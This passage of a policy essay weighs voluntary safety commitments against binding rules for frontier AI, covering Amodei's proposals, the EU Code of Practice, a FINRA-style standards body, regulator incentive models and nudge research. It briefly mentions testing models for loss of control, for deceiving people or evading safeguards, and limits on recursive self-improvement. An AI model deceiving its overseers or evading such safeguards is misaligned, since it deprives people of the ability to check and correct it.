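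Amodei used to support lighter rules. Anthropic backed the state transparency laws, but by June 2026 Amodei wanted to go beyond them, with regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees the safety of aircraft. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warned of a commercially driven "race to the bottom" and proposed slowing the whole field. The November essay set out five principles for legislation, which Stanton describes in detail:

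1. Developers would assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside testers they license, would examine frontier models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. The government could block a release, or even internal training and use, but only through a well-defined administrative process.
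3. Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company with "roughly employee-like access".
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without human involvement. For example, a company might have to wait before it used a much more capable model to help build the next one.
5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

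The speed limits most need a law that applies to everyone, because a company that follows them alone gives its rivals time to overtake it. Anthropic has still adopted a small version of the fourth principle. It waits 14 days before each new model works on making future models more capable. An American law can't bind Chinese developers, so Amodei would combine it with export controls on chips, blocks on Chinese access to data centres abroad, and measures against distillation (training one model on another's output).

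If every developer secretly wanted such a law, one would expect them to ask for similar ones. They don't. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, compared the public positions of five companies on who should control the release of new models:

| Company | Position on control of releases |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency that can test models and block their release |
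| Microsoft (in 2023) | A new regulator that licenses models and the data centres that train them |
| OpenAI | A stronger federal testing centre, with no position on whether it could stop a release |
| Google | A supervised industry body to which developers certify their own models |
| Meta | No review before release, but government access to models during training |

Meta objects that the United States could lose its lead if it is delayed by even a month. That is still an argument about rivals, but foreign ones that the law would not cover. Anthropic's position fits the theory better, though it has other possible explanations. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to suit itself. Karpf shares Amodei's worry about a race driven by commercial incentives, and replies that this is a reason not to let the industry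 police itself. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter to the Senate in which a coalition of organisations likewise asked that "the government, not AI companies" set the standards.

### Where weak rules backfire

A binding rule can reduce safety if it applies to the wrong company. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for one use, such as medical screening. A regulator may first set a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The two companies then bargain over how to split the revenue. After that, the developer decides how safe to make the model, and the specialist can make it safer.

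In the simplest version, which leaves out the technology's performance, the profits are

developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

where β₀ is the level of safety when the developer hands the model over, β₁ is the final level, r is the revenue that each unit of safety brings in, and δ is the developer's share of it. The constants c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for each company. Because costs rise with the square of the improvement, each further step costs more than the last.

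Suppose each unit of safety brings in $2 million, both cost constants are $1 million, and the companies split the revenue equally. (Laufer and colleagues also let the companies bargain over the split.) With no rule, each company improves safety until the next small step would cost more than its half of the extra revenue. Each adds half a unit, so the final safety level is 1.

Now the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.9, below the level of 1 it already reached. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.9 even if it starts from nothing, so the developer spends nothing on safety, which loses it $100,000 of revenue but saves $250,000 of costs. The specialist does all the safety work for a profit of $90,000, just enough to keep it in the market, and final safety falls from 1 to 0.9.

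| Minimum safety level | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | $750,000 | $750,000 |
| Specialist 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | $900,000 | $90,000 |
| Specialist 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | $1,189,000 | $0 |
| Developer 0.6, specialist 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | $840,000 | $840,000 |

A stricter rule for the specialist alone raises safety, but the developer pushes nearly all of the cost onto the specialist and takes all of the profit. With a minimum for each company, safety rises and both earn more than they would without any rule. Without a rule, each company stops too early because half of the revenue from any further improvement would go to the other. The minimums commit both companies to the extra work, so each gains from what the other does.

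Laufer and colleagues found that backfiring occurs across a wide range of settings, as long as, without the rule, the developer would have invested something in safety and the specialist would have made a profit. In their three-specialist example, regulating only the specialists made two of the three products less safe, while regulating only the developer made all three slightly safer.

California's and New York's laws put duties on developers, so they don't fit the backfiring pattern. A law that required banks to filter their chatbots' answers but imposed no duties on the companies that supply the AI models might fit it. The economic model is less useful on the larger dispute over binding rules, because it assumes that customers pay for safety and that nobody breaks the rules, and it leaves out rival developers and harm to outsiders. It shows that companies can profit from a rule that binds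 them, but those companies are a supplier and its customer, while Amodei's argument concerns competitors.

### Crowding out

Accepting weak voluntary measures as a first step would be a mistake if adopting them reduced support for stronger ones. Three behavioural researchers looked for this effect in six experiments, mostly about climate policy. The weak measure was a default that put households on a renewable energy plan unless they opted out, and the strong one was a carbon tax, which would cut emissions far more.

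In the first experiment, 201 people made a hypothetical policy decision. Of those who could only accept or reject the tax, 70% accepted it. Among those who could choose the tax, the default, both or neither, only 55% chose the tax, alone or with the default. In a repeat with 800 people, the drops were smaller, from 72% to 63%, and from 46% to 38% when the researchers emphasised how much the tax would hurt. Neither of these smaller drops was statistically significant.

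The third experiment tested whether people just dislike adopting two policies at once by offering some participants a default for retirement saving instead. With that default, support for the carbon tax stayed at 44%, while the green energy default lowered it from 45% to 26%. In the fourth experiment, 61% supported the tax when the researchers asked about it first, and 43% when they asked about the green energy default first. Asking first about a default for pensions similarly lowered support for higher social security taxes.

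The fifth experiment used 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had held jobs in which they influenced policy. Their support for the carbon tax was 76% when they were asked about it first and 59% when they were asked about the default first, so the order of the questions affected experts too.

In the last experiment, the researchers removed the effect. Asking about the default first lowered support for the tax from 70% to 60%, a drop just short of statistical significance. But when the researchers explained how little the default would reduce total emissions, support for the tax was 72%. When they instead explained that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes, it was 73%. Neither explanation made the default noticeably less popular. The most likely interpretation is that people had seen the default as a painless solution, and became more willing to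 support the tax when they learned that the default would do little or that the tax would hurt less than they thought.

These were survey answers about imaginary decisions, none of them about AI policy. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), by Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz, is closer to the AI case because it studies promises by companies. In its experiments, voters, activists and government officials read about firms' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. This is a problem for supporters of voluntary AI commitments, because getting every major developer to sign makes a commitment more useful but may also make a law less likely.

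The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein made a broader argument in *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022). They had long supported small interventions aimed at individuals, but came to think this was a mistake because the benefits were modest and the focus on individuals drew attention away from systemic changes such as taxes and regulation. Companies that oppose such changes have encouraged this focus, as the oil company BP did by promoting the idea of a personal carbon footprint. In AI, the nearest equivalent would be teaching employees to use chatbots responsibly without regulating developers. The argument applies less directly to defaults for companies, because those defaults already address part of the system.

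### The blocked Senate bill

On 29 September 2026, the day Trump and the companies signed the Joint Commitment, a Republican senator blocked a bill that would have made safety reviews mandatory. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have had to adopt safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have had to report incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

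The bill's sponsor, Democrat Mark Warner, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Ted Cruz of Texas objected.

Voluntary commitments may be crowding out legislation. The best evidence comes from Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. After meeting AI executives at the White House, he declined to commit to any legislation and instead praised the industry's "statement of principles", with its layers of internal and external review, Roll Call reported.

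But the order of events suggests that the commitment didn't kill the bill. Cruz objected before the White House released the document. Two weeks earlier, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) had already reported that the chance to act before the midterm elections was essentially gone. On the morning of the signing, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that negotiations over a separate bill were stuck. According to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026), senators had been discussing a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

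Cruz also gave other reasons, saying that Warner's bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, that a federal law should deal with the patchwork of state laws, and that Congress shouldn't legislate hastily. A procedure that one senator can stop is also a poor measure of a bill's support. Support for legislation continued afterwards. Warner promised to keep pushing, and a spokesperson for the Senate's Democratic leader said in November that AI would be a top priority for the new majority.

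Some people would welcome some crowding out. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) praised the commitment as a positive step in many ways and a path towards a standard of self-regulation.

Voluntary practice may also make laws easier to pass. That would explain why the successful state bills mirrored what companies already did, as CSIS found. Twenty companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, more than a year before California enacted similar duties. Legislators could then present the law as requiring companies to keep doing something feasible.

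A less encouraging explanation for the pattern is that companies have enough influence to stop any bill that would change their behaviour. Consistent with this, New York's bill lost its requirement for outside evaluation after what CSIS describes as fierce opposition. But Illinois's audit requirement shows that a bill can become law even when it demands more than companies already do.

### Compliance on paper

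The main objection to mandates is that companies may comply with the wording of a rule without changing anything important. The EU's duty to report serious AI incidents already shows signs of trouble. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. It also hasn't said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI attributes this at least partly to legal uncertainty about which incidents the duty covers. Such uncertainty can let a company stay silent without clearly breaking the law.

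Surgical safety checklists offer a larger test. The team stops at set points to confirm, for example, the patient's identity, the site of the operation and any allergies. Alex Haynes and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, introduced a checklist at eight hospitals that had agreed to take part, each in a different country. Deaths fell by almost half. Health authorities around the world then promoted checklists, and from July 2010 Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. David Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared the three months before each of 101 hospitals adopted a checklist with the three months after.

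| | Haynes: before | Haynes: after | Urbach: before | Urbach: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations studied | 3,733 | 3,955 | 109,341 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% | 7.0% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The data are compatible with a drop of up to about 20% in the odds of death, but they rule out an improvement close to that in the first trial. The hospitals reported very high compliance, but in an editorial published with the study, the surgeon Lucian Leape suggested that the checklist had probably failed because many teams weren't really using it. A team can tick the boxes in a moment, but getting a surgeon to pause and listen to a nurse takes training and local support, which the hospitals in the first trial had received.

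Compulsion may not be the whole explanation. The first trial had no comparison hospitals, so other improvements made at the same time could have inflated its result. Ontario's patients were also at lower risk to begin with. Urbach and colleagues had no group of Ontario hospitals that chose to adopt the checklist, so nobody knows whether a voluntary programme on that scale would have done better.

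Still, the Ontario result is a warning for laws that mainly require documents. A developer can publish a safety framework, as California demands, while its staff ignore odd test results. Enforcement that checks what people do has a better record. David Levine, the economist who criticised the evidence for OSHA's voluntary programme, and two colleagues studied Californian workplaces that the state's safety regulator had inspected at random. Injuries fell by 9.4% compared with similar uninspected workplaces, with no detectable loss of jobs. A careless decision about an AI model is harder for an inspector to see than a missing guard on a machine, so Amodei's proposal for evaluators with employee-level access may matter more than another published framework.

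## The case for rules that make the safe choice easy

Some people see no need to choose between defaults and mandates, because the two work on different companies. A preset or template helps a company that is willing to act safely but short of time or expertise. A penalty works on a company that has calculated the cost of the safe option and would rather not pay it. One rule can reach both kinds of company by providing a ready-made safe option and setting a high enough penalty for departing from it.

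Suppose the cloud company with the filtered model has 100 customers. Ninety are banks that each lose $40,000 of business a year because of the filter. Ten are drug research firms that each lose $500,000 a year because the filter blocks ordinary questions about chemistry. If turning the filter off requires only the $2,000 form, every customer that compares the costs will do it. A law against turning it off keeps all 100 filters on, but costs the research firms a total of $5 million a year. A different law might let customers turn the filter off if they pass an outside safety review costing $60,000 a year. The banks would then keep the filter, while the research firms would pay for the review and turn it off.

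The $60,000 price screens out customers who would gain little from leaving the default, but willingness to pay it is a poor guide to how safely a customer would behave. A careless firm with a lucrative idea could afford it too. The reviewer therefore has to be able to refuse customers, and somebody has to check the reviewer's decisions.

Schemes of this kind, most of them from outside AI, settle these points differently:

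| Scheme | Who sets the safe option | Who may leave it | Price of leaving | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic pension enrolment (US) | Congress | Workers, but not most employers with new plans | A short form | Tax and labour authorities |
| Code of Practice (EU) | Independent experts | Any AI developer | Proving compliance another way | The EU's AI Office |
| "Comply or explain" codes | The code's drafters | Any listed company | A published reason | Mostly shareholders |
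| Supervised self-regulation | An industry body, with government approval | Nobody who wants to stay in the market | Losing the market | The body, with an agency above it |
| Gatekeeper's condition | The gatekeeper | Anyone who can go elsewhere | Losing the service | The gatekeeper |

### A legal duty to set a default

Many American employers offer a retirement account called a 401(k) and add money to match what each worker saves. Under automatic enrolment, the employer deducts savings from a new worker's pay unless the worker objects. Employers had long been allowed to do this, but some worried about state laws against deducting pay without written consent, or about lawsuits if a default investment lost money. The Pension Protection Act of 2006 overrode those state laws and protected employers who put the money into approved types of fund.

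This was a safe harbour, and more employers adopted automatic enrolment after it was introduced. Vanguard, a large investment company, reports in its annual *How America Saves* that about 10% of the plans it administers used automatic enrolment in 2006 and 58% did by the end of 2022. Among plans with at least 1,000 members, the share was 76%. Some of the growth might have happened without the Act, and because every employer got the protection at once, there is no comparison group to test this. After sixteen years, about four in ten of all the plans Vanguard administers still left enrolment to the worker. One likely reason is that automatic enrolment costs an employer money, because it has to match the savings of everyone who joins.

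Congress then made it compulsory for most new plans. Under the SECURE 2.0 Act of 2022, as NBER's *Nudges and Retirement Saving* (2024) describes it, most 401(k) plans set up after 2022 must enrol new workers automatically and raise their contributions over time unless they object. The employer loses its choice and the worker keeps one. (The effect on workers' savings is smaller than early studies suggested.)

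The duty doesn't apply to older plans, so employers that weren't enrolling workers automatically by 2022 still don't have to. An employer can also avoid it by offering no plan at all, although NBER notes that ten states require employers without a 401(k) to enrol their workers in individual retirement accounts. An AI law with the same exemption for existing products would leave out the models already in use.

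An AI rule modelled more closely on pension enrolment would require cloud companies to sell models with the filter on and let customers turn it off. A bank using the model could therefore still choose to remove the filter. An easy opt-out makes sense for pensions because a worker who opts out mostly affects their own retirement. A bank that turns off a filter can put other people at risk, so there is a stronger case for requiring it to do more than fill in a form.

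### A code of practice beneath a law

The EU's AI Act states the duties of AI developers in general terms, and its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. Thirteen independent experts drew up the Code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while its chapter on safety and security applies only to the most advanced models.

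The Act's duties bind companies whether or not they sign the Code. A signatory can demonstrate compliance by showing the AI Office, which enforces these parts of the Act, that it follows the Code. The European Commission's *General FAQ* tells companies that don't sign to "demonstrate compliance through other means", which in practice means devising their own methods and persuading officials that they are adequate. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. However, the Code warns that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

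Strictly speaking, the Code isn't a default, because a company that does nothing hasn't signed it. It works by lowering compliance cost. A recent addition shows how. Commitment 8 of the Code deals with who inside a company is responsible for severe risks, and in October 2026 the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) set out how to interpret it, with a detailed checklist. A developer must assign four responsibilities:

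- risk oversight
- risk ownership
- risk support and monitoring
- risk assurance

The developer must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote "a healthy risk culture". These arrangements overlap a good deal with the layers of the Joint Commitment in Washington. The difference is that a European developer that ignores them must still comply with the Act in some other way, and faces fines if it fails. The culture requirement will be the hardest to check, for the reasons Arbel gave.

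Most of the large Western developers signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission's list had 21 names in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google signed while warning that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), xAI called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach" and said other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation". Meta refused to sign. No leading Chinese developer, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot, is on the list.

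This take-up is encouraging, but it isn't evidence that companies would adopt such a code without a law, because the signatories were choosing how to meet duties they already had. The law matters most clearly for the companies that refused. A company that refuses to join a purely voluntary scheme has no duties under it, but Meta still has to comply with the AI Act, and xAI still has to comply with the Act's copyright requirements.

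How much that is worth depends on enforcement, which has only just started. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the European market and impose fines. On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose a systemic risk. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, called the earlier approach "very cooperative". He thinks the Office now expects companies to have their documents ready and to have either signed the Code or found another way to comply (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. But its evaluation unit, which has to examine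 the models of companies that employ thousands, had just 36 staff when the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

Critics of such codes worry that companies will treat the minimum as a maximum. A developer that has completed the checklist has little legal reason to run a better test devised by its own staff. The Code partly addresses this because following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance, so the AI Office can still object to a signatory whose practices fall short of the Act. But that gives companies less of the certainty they signed up to get. A firmer safe harbour would attract more companies but give them even less reason to exceed the minimum.

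A code also doesn't have to be weak. CSIS found that the EU's regime covers more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any American state law. In the United States, a federal law might override stricter state ones. In a letter that ARI published in September, a coalition asked Congress for a strong minimum standard that states could build on, so that a weak national standard wouldn't limit their rules.

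### Comply or explain

Corporate governance has a longer record with rules that companies may depart from if they explain why, and Britain has used them since the early 1990s. Its governance code says, for example, that the chair and chief executive should be different people. A listed company must either comply with each provision or publish its reason for not doing so. The code is therefore a real default, since a company with no reason to give has to follow it. Shareholders are supposed to judge the explanations, and can vote against the directors if they aren't satisfied.

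Compliance with the code has been high. The accounting firm Grant Thornton found that about seven in ten of Britain's 350 largest listed companies reported following every provision in 2018. But companies that depart from the code often explain themselves poorly. Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud (2010), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, found that compliance had risen over time but that these companies often gave standard, uninformative reasons. RiskMetrics and its partners, in a 2009 study for the European Commission, judged the explanation insufficient in more than 60% of departures across the EU. Both studies are old, but they point to a specific weakness. If nobody rejects bad explanations, a company can depart from the code just by writing a paragraph.

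High compliance may also be weak evidence of how companies would treat an expensive safety practice, because many governance provisions cost a large company almost nothing.

California's SB 53 contains an even weaker version of this approach. CSIS notes that developers must disclose whether they used an outside audit, but the law doesn't require one, and developers that go without don't have to say why. Requiring an explanation would be a small change, though the governance record suggests it would achieve little unless an official could send the explanation back.

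### An industry regulator under government supervision

American stockbrokers answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by their industry and supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its members must follow its rules, which the government can approve or change. An essay in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, argued for an AI equivalent. It pointed out that every major frontier developer except xAI already belongs to an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, which helps members coordinate their risk management. But the group lacks "statutory authority, mandatory membership, and government oversight".

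Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published the best-known proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July 2026. Under this proposal, a standards body would write tests for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or evades its safeguards. Any model that scored above certain thresholds on the body's benchmarks would count as a frontier model, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its developer released it openly. Less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt.

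Leaving would become harder in stages. At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The tests would change, perhaps every quarter. Developers would help write the early ones, but the body would eventually need secret tests of its own, so that companies couldn't tune their models to pass. If the danger seemed serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown.

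Supporters prefer a private body to an ordinary agency because it can change its tests faster than the government can change a regulation, and it can use industry money to pay salaries that compete with those at AI companies. The proposal starts with voluntary reviews and delays the mandate until people know which tests work. This partly answers the objection that nobody yet knows what to require.

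Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC and replace improvised controls such as those on Fable 5, according to a second essay in Lawfare. Officials had put similar pressure on OpenAI, and lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. But an executive order reached only the draft stage. Gold (2026) wrote in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised Trump against a standards body. Citing the news site The Information, 李 reported in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also opposed it, and that the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves first.

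The three companies now plan to do that without the supervision. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they hope to launch the authority by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. Nobody has announced what it could do to a company that broke its rules. It is modelled on FINRA, but without legal backing or compulsory membership it would be closer to the Frontier Model Forum. Under the Joint Commitment, the companies have also agreed to hire auditors by 31 December, perhaps before the body that is supposed to certify them exists.

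### Capture, and how to pay an inspector

An industry that pays for its regulator may end up controlling it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares this danger to credit ratings, where companies paid the agencies that rated their debt. That arrangement lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. To guard against industry control, FINRA has more public members than industry members on its board. But public members can develop conflicts of interest over time, and the board's priorities can then move away from the public's.

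The essay proposes separating three jobs: defining what counts as "safe" and "tested", providing shared testing equipment, and running the evaluations. Only money from outside the industry would fund the definitions, but AI companies could pay for the equipment. The essay also proposes guaranteeing evaluators access to models, because each company now decides what outsiders may see, release by release and under non-disclosure agreements.

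A proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum by a writer who posts as Mark would give the companies a larger role. Each member firm would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the supervising agency, and laboratory staff would help write the audit rules. Mark accepts that capture is a real concern, but replies that AI companies already influence policy through opaque lobbying, which the proposal would replace with a formal, public process. The reply has some force, since no regulator is immune to influence from the companies it regulates. But companies with board seats could keep lobbying, so it isn't clear that the formal process would replace it.

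How a regulator earns its money may matter as much as who sits on its board. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which every AI company must submit to a private regulator licensed by the government. The regulator first decides whether to invest in good detection methods. The companies see its choice and then decide how safely to work. A company that skips safety work develops its AI faster and is more likely to win the market, unless a regulator catches it and slows it down. Under some conditions, companies therefore work safely only if the regulator has invested in good detection.

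In a hypothetical example, a good regulator loses $1 million a year before any government payment because detection is expensive, while a regulator that detects nothing breaks even. The government has $3 million to offer. If it offers this money as a bounty for catching unsafe companies, the good regulator still loses $1 million, because companies under it behave safely and it catches nobody. The regulator would do better to detect nothing, and then the companies would go back to cutting corners.

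Bova and colleagues recommend paying every regulator except those that the government finds to have missed unsafe conduct. The good regulator then gets its $3 million and ends up with $2 million. A regulator that detects nothing keeps the payment only if the government fails to notice. If the chance of the government noticing is q, the poor regulator expects

$3 million × (1 − q)

which is less than $2 million only if q is above one third. So the payments work if the government discovers more than one miss in three, and otherwise they reward bad inspection. Bova and colleagues likewise stress that the government must keep a strong capacity of its own to watch the market. They also found a cost. Where the risk of disaster is low and cutting corners saves a lot of time, a successful regulator slows companies down for little benefit.

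The model is a reason to prefer supervised self-regulation to the form the three laboratories are planning, because their plan has no government to notice what the inspectors miss. The model assumes that regulators can learn to detect unsafe development, which is uncertain. According to the Council on Foreign Relations essay, there is no settled science of testing frontier models, and a certificate issued on one date is of little use for judging a system that keeps changing.

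Even good inspectors need someone to act on their findings. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, said in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". One such tool would be a duty to fix what the testers find. Graham Steele draws a similar lesson from banking in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (2026), where he would give industry bodies a part in regulating AI but never the whole job.

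Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) supports an AI version of FINRA but mentions an older complaint that such bodies are unaccountable private organisations using powers that belong to the government. A Cato Institute essay argues that "Congress cannot copy and paste FINRA into the AI context", because writing rules, judging disputes and punishing companies raise different constitutional problems. A cautious design might give the private body only technical work, such as writing tests and accrediting auditors, and let a government agency impose fines and block releases. This would be slower, because the agency would have to agree before any action was taken against a company.

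### Conditions set by a gatekeeper

A private company can sometimes impose a requirement that no legislature has passed. Browser makers did this to get websites to encrypt their traffic. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, required two-factor login. This asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so that a stolen password isn't enough to break in.

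GitHub had offered two-factor login since 2013. In May 2022 it reported that only about 16.5% of its active users had turned it on, although it was free and protected their own work. GitHub then announced that it would require two-factor login for everyone who contributed code, and phased in the requirement from March 2023. Users who ignored the deadline lost normal access until they complied. By April 2024, GitHub reported, nearly 95% of the contributors who had received the requirement in 2023 had enrolled.

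The percentages describe different groups, because GitHub started with contributors whose accounts mattered most and who may have been more willing, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Still, these were mostly individual programmers adopting something that took a few minutes and that a computer could check automatically. A cloud company could check just as easily that a bank's filter was on, but not whether a developer had properly investigated an odd test result, so gatekeepers suit safeguards that leave a visible trace.

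GitHub could also insist because leaving is hard for a programmer whose colleagues all use the site. Cloud companies have less freedom, because one that demanded an expensive safety review could lose customers to another that didn't. Developers face the same competitive pressure.

The biggest cloud companies, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, pose a further problem because they rent out computing power and models to other firms while building models of their own. Any of them could set a condition in the name of safety that its own products met and a rival's did not. Rubio-Licht reported that Elon Musk suggested in September that leading developers test one another's models before release. His proposal has the same weakness, because a company that examines a competitor's unreleased model has a reason to find faults in it, and perhaps to copy it.

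The planned standards authority also raises the issue. According to 李, Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside its first round of evaluations but could come under its standards later, and some in the industry fear that it will become a barrier to competitors who had little say in the rules. Supporters of gatekeeping can reply that the conditions should be public, apply equally to the gatekeeper's own products and allow independent appeals. An insurer would also have less of a conflict of interest, since it doesn't sell a competing model. But a gatekeeper has no obvious reason to accept limits on its power voluntarily, so enforcing them would probably take competition law or a new binding rule.

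## Whether the evidence that defaults work has survived replication

A safe default helps only if more people or organisations end up with the safe option than would have chosen it anyway. Most research on this tests individuals, such as workers choosing a pension, and is part of a larger literature on nudges. Since 2022, researchers have disputed how much of that literature reflects real effects. Companies may respond differently from individuals, but if defaults don't affect individuals, there is little reason to expect them to affect companies.

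### Measuring what a nudge does

Nudge studies measure different things, such as dollars saved or the share of people who register as organ donors. To combine them, researchers convert each result into an effect size, usually Cohen's d:

d = (average with the nudge − average without it) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much individuals differ from one another. If workers save $2,000 a year on average, with a standard deviation of $1,000, a nudge that raises the average to $2,430 has an effect of 0.43 standard deviations (d = 0.43). Researchers conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

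For yes-or-no choices, one common conversion has a simple form when half of people would say yes without the nudge. The share with the nudge is then

(1 + sin d) / 2

with d in radians. An effect of 0.43 would raise the share from 50% to 71%, while an effect of 0.04 would raise it only to 52%.

Publication bias occurs when journals publish successful studies more often than unsuccessful ones, or when researchers don't write up the failures. Suppose 1,000 teams test a nudge that does nothing. By luck alone, about 50 will get a statistically significant result, and in about 25 of those the nudge will seem to work. If only those 25 publish, the nudge will look reliably effective. Small studies add to the problem because they have to find a large effect to reach significance. When small published studies report larger effects than big ones, researchers suspect that other small studies went unpublished.

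Heterogeneity means that the true effect differs between nudges or settings, so chance doesn't explain all the variation in study results. *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions* (Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) compares nudges to a sleeping pill that adds eight minutes of sleep a night on average. For a particular person, it might add 108 minutes or take away 92, and nobody could predict which.

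### The dispute over the average nudge

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) pooled results from more than 200 publications and first reported an average effect of d = 0.45. According to Collins (2022), in *How big is the effect of a nudge?*, the statistician Andrew Gelman called that "huge" and found it implausible that such small interventions would shift people by almost half a standard deviation. A correction lowered the average to 0.43, based on 447 effects from 212 publications.

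Mertens and colleagues themselves found signs of publication bias. They calculated that the average effect would fall to 0.31 if the bias was moderate and to 0.08 if it was severe. They thought the evidence for severe bias was only partial, so they kept the uncorrected figure as their main result.

In July 2022 two other groups published reanalyses of the same data. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, combined several statistical models of the bias. Some of these models estimate how much more likely significant results are to be published, then give extra weight to the kinds of result that tend to go missing. Others measure how quickly effects shrink as studies get larger, then extrapolate to a study so large that chance would not affect its result. Maier and colleagues averaged the models, giving most weight to those that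 best predicted the data, which reduced the average effect to 0.04.

Maier and colleagues found that the data were about equally probable whether the true average effect of nudges was zero or not, so "No evidence" in their title should not be read as evidence that nudges fail. They also split the nudges into three types. The evidence for a zero average was strong for nudges that provide information and moderate for those that help people carry out what they already intend, such as reminders. It was inconclusive for nudges that change how the options are arranged.

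Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections and got averages of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08. They were more concerned about the spread. If the bias was severe, 95% of the effects would lie between −0.92 and 1.08, from strongly harmful to strongly helpful. The two reanalyses give good reason not to expect an effect of 0.43 from a randomly chosen nudge, but they are consistent with some nudges working very well.

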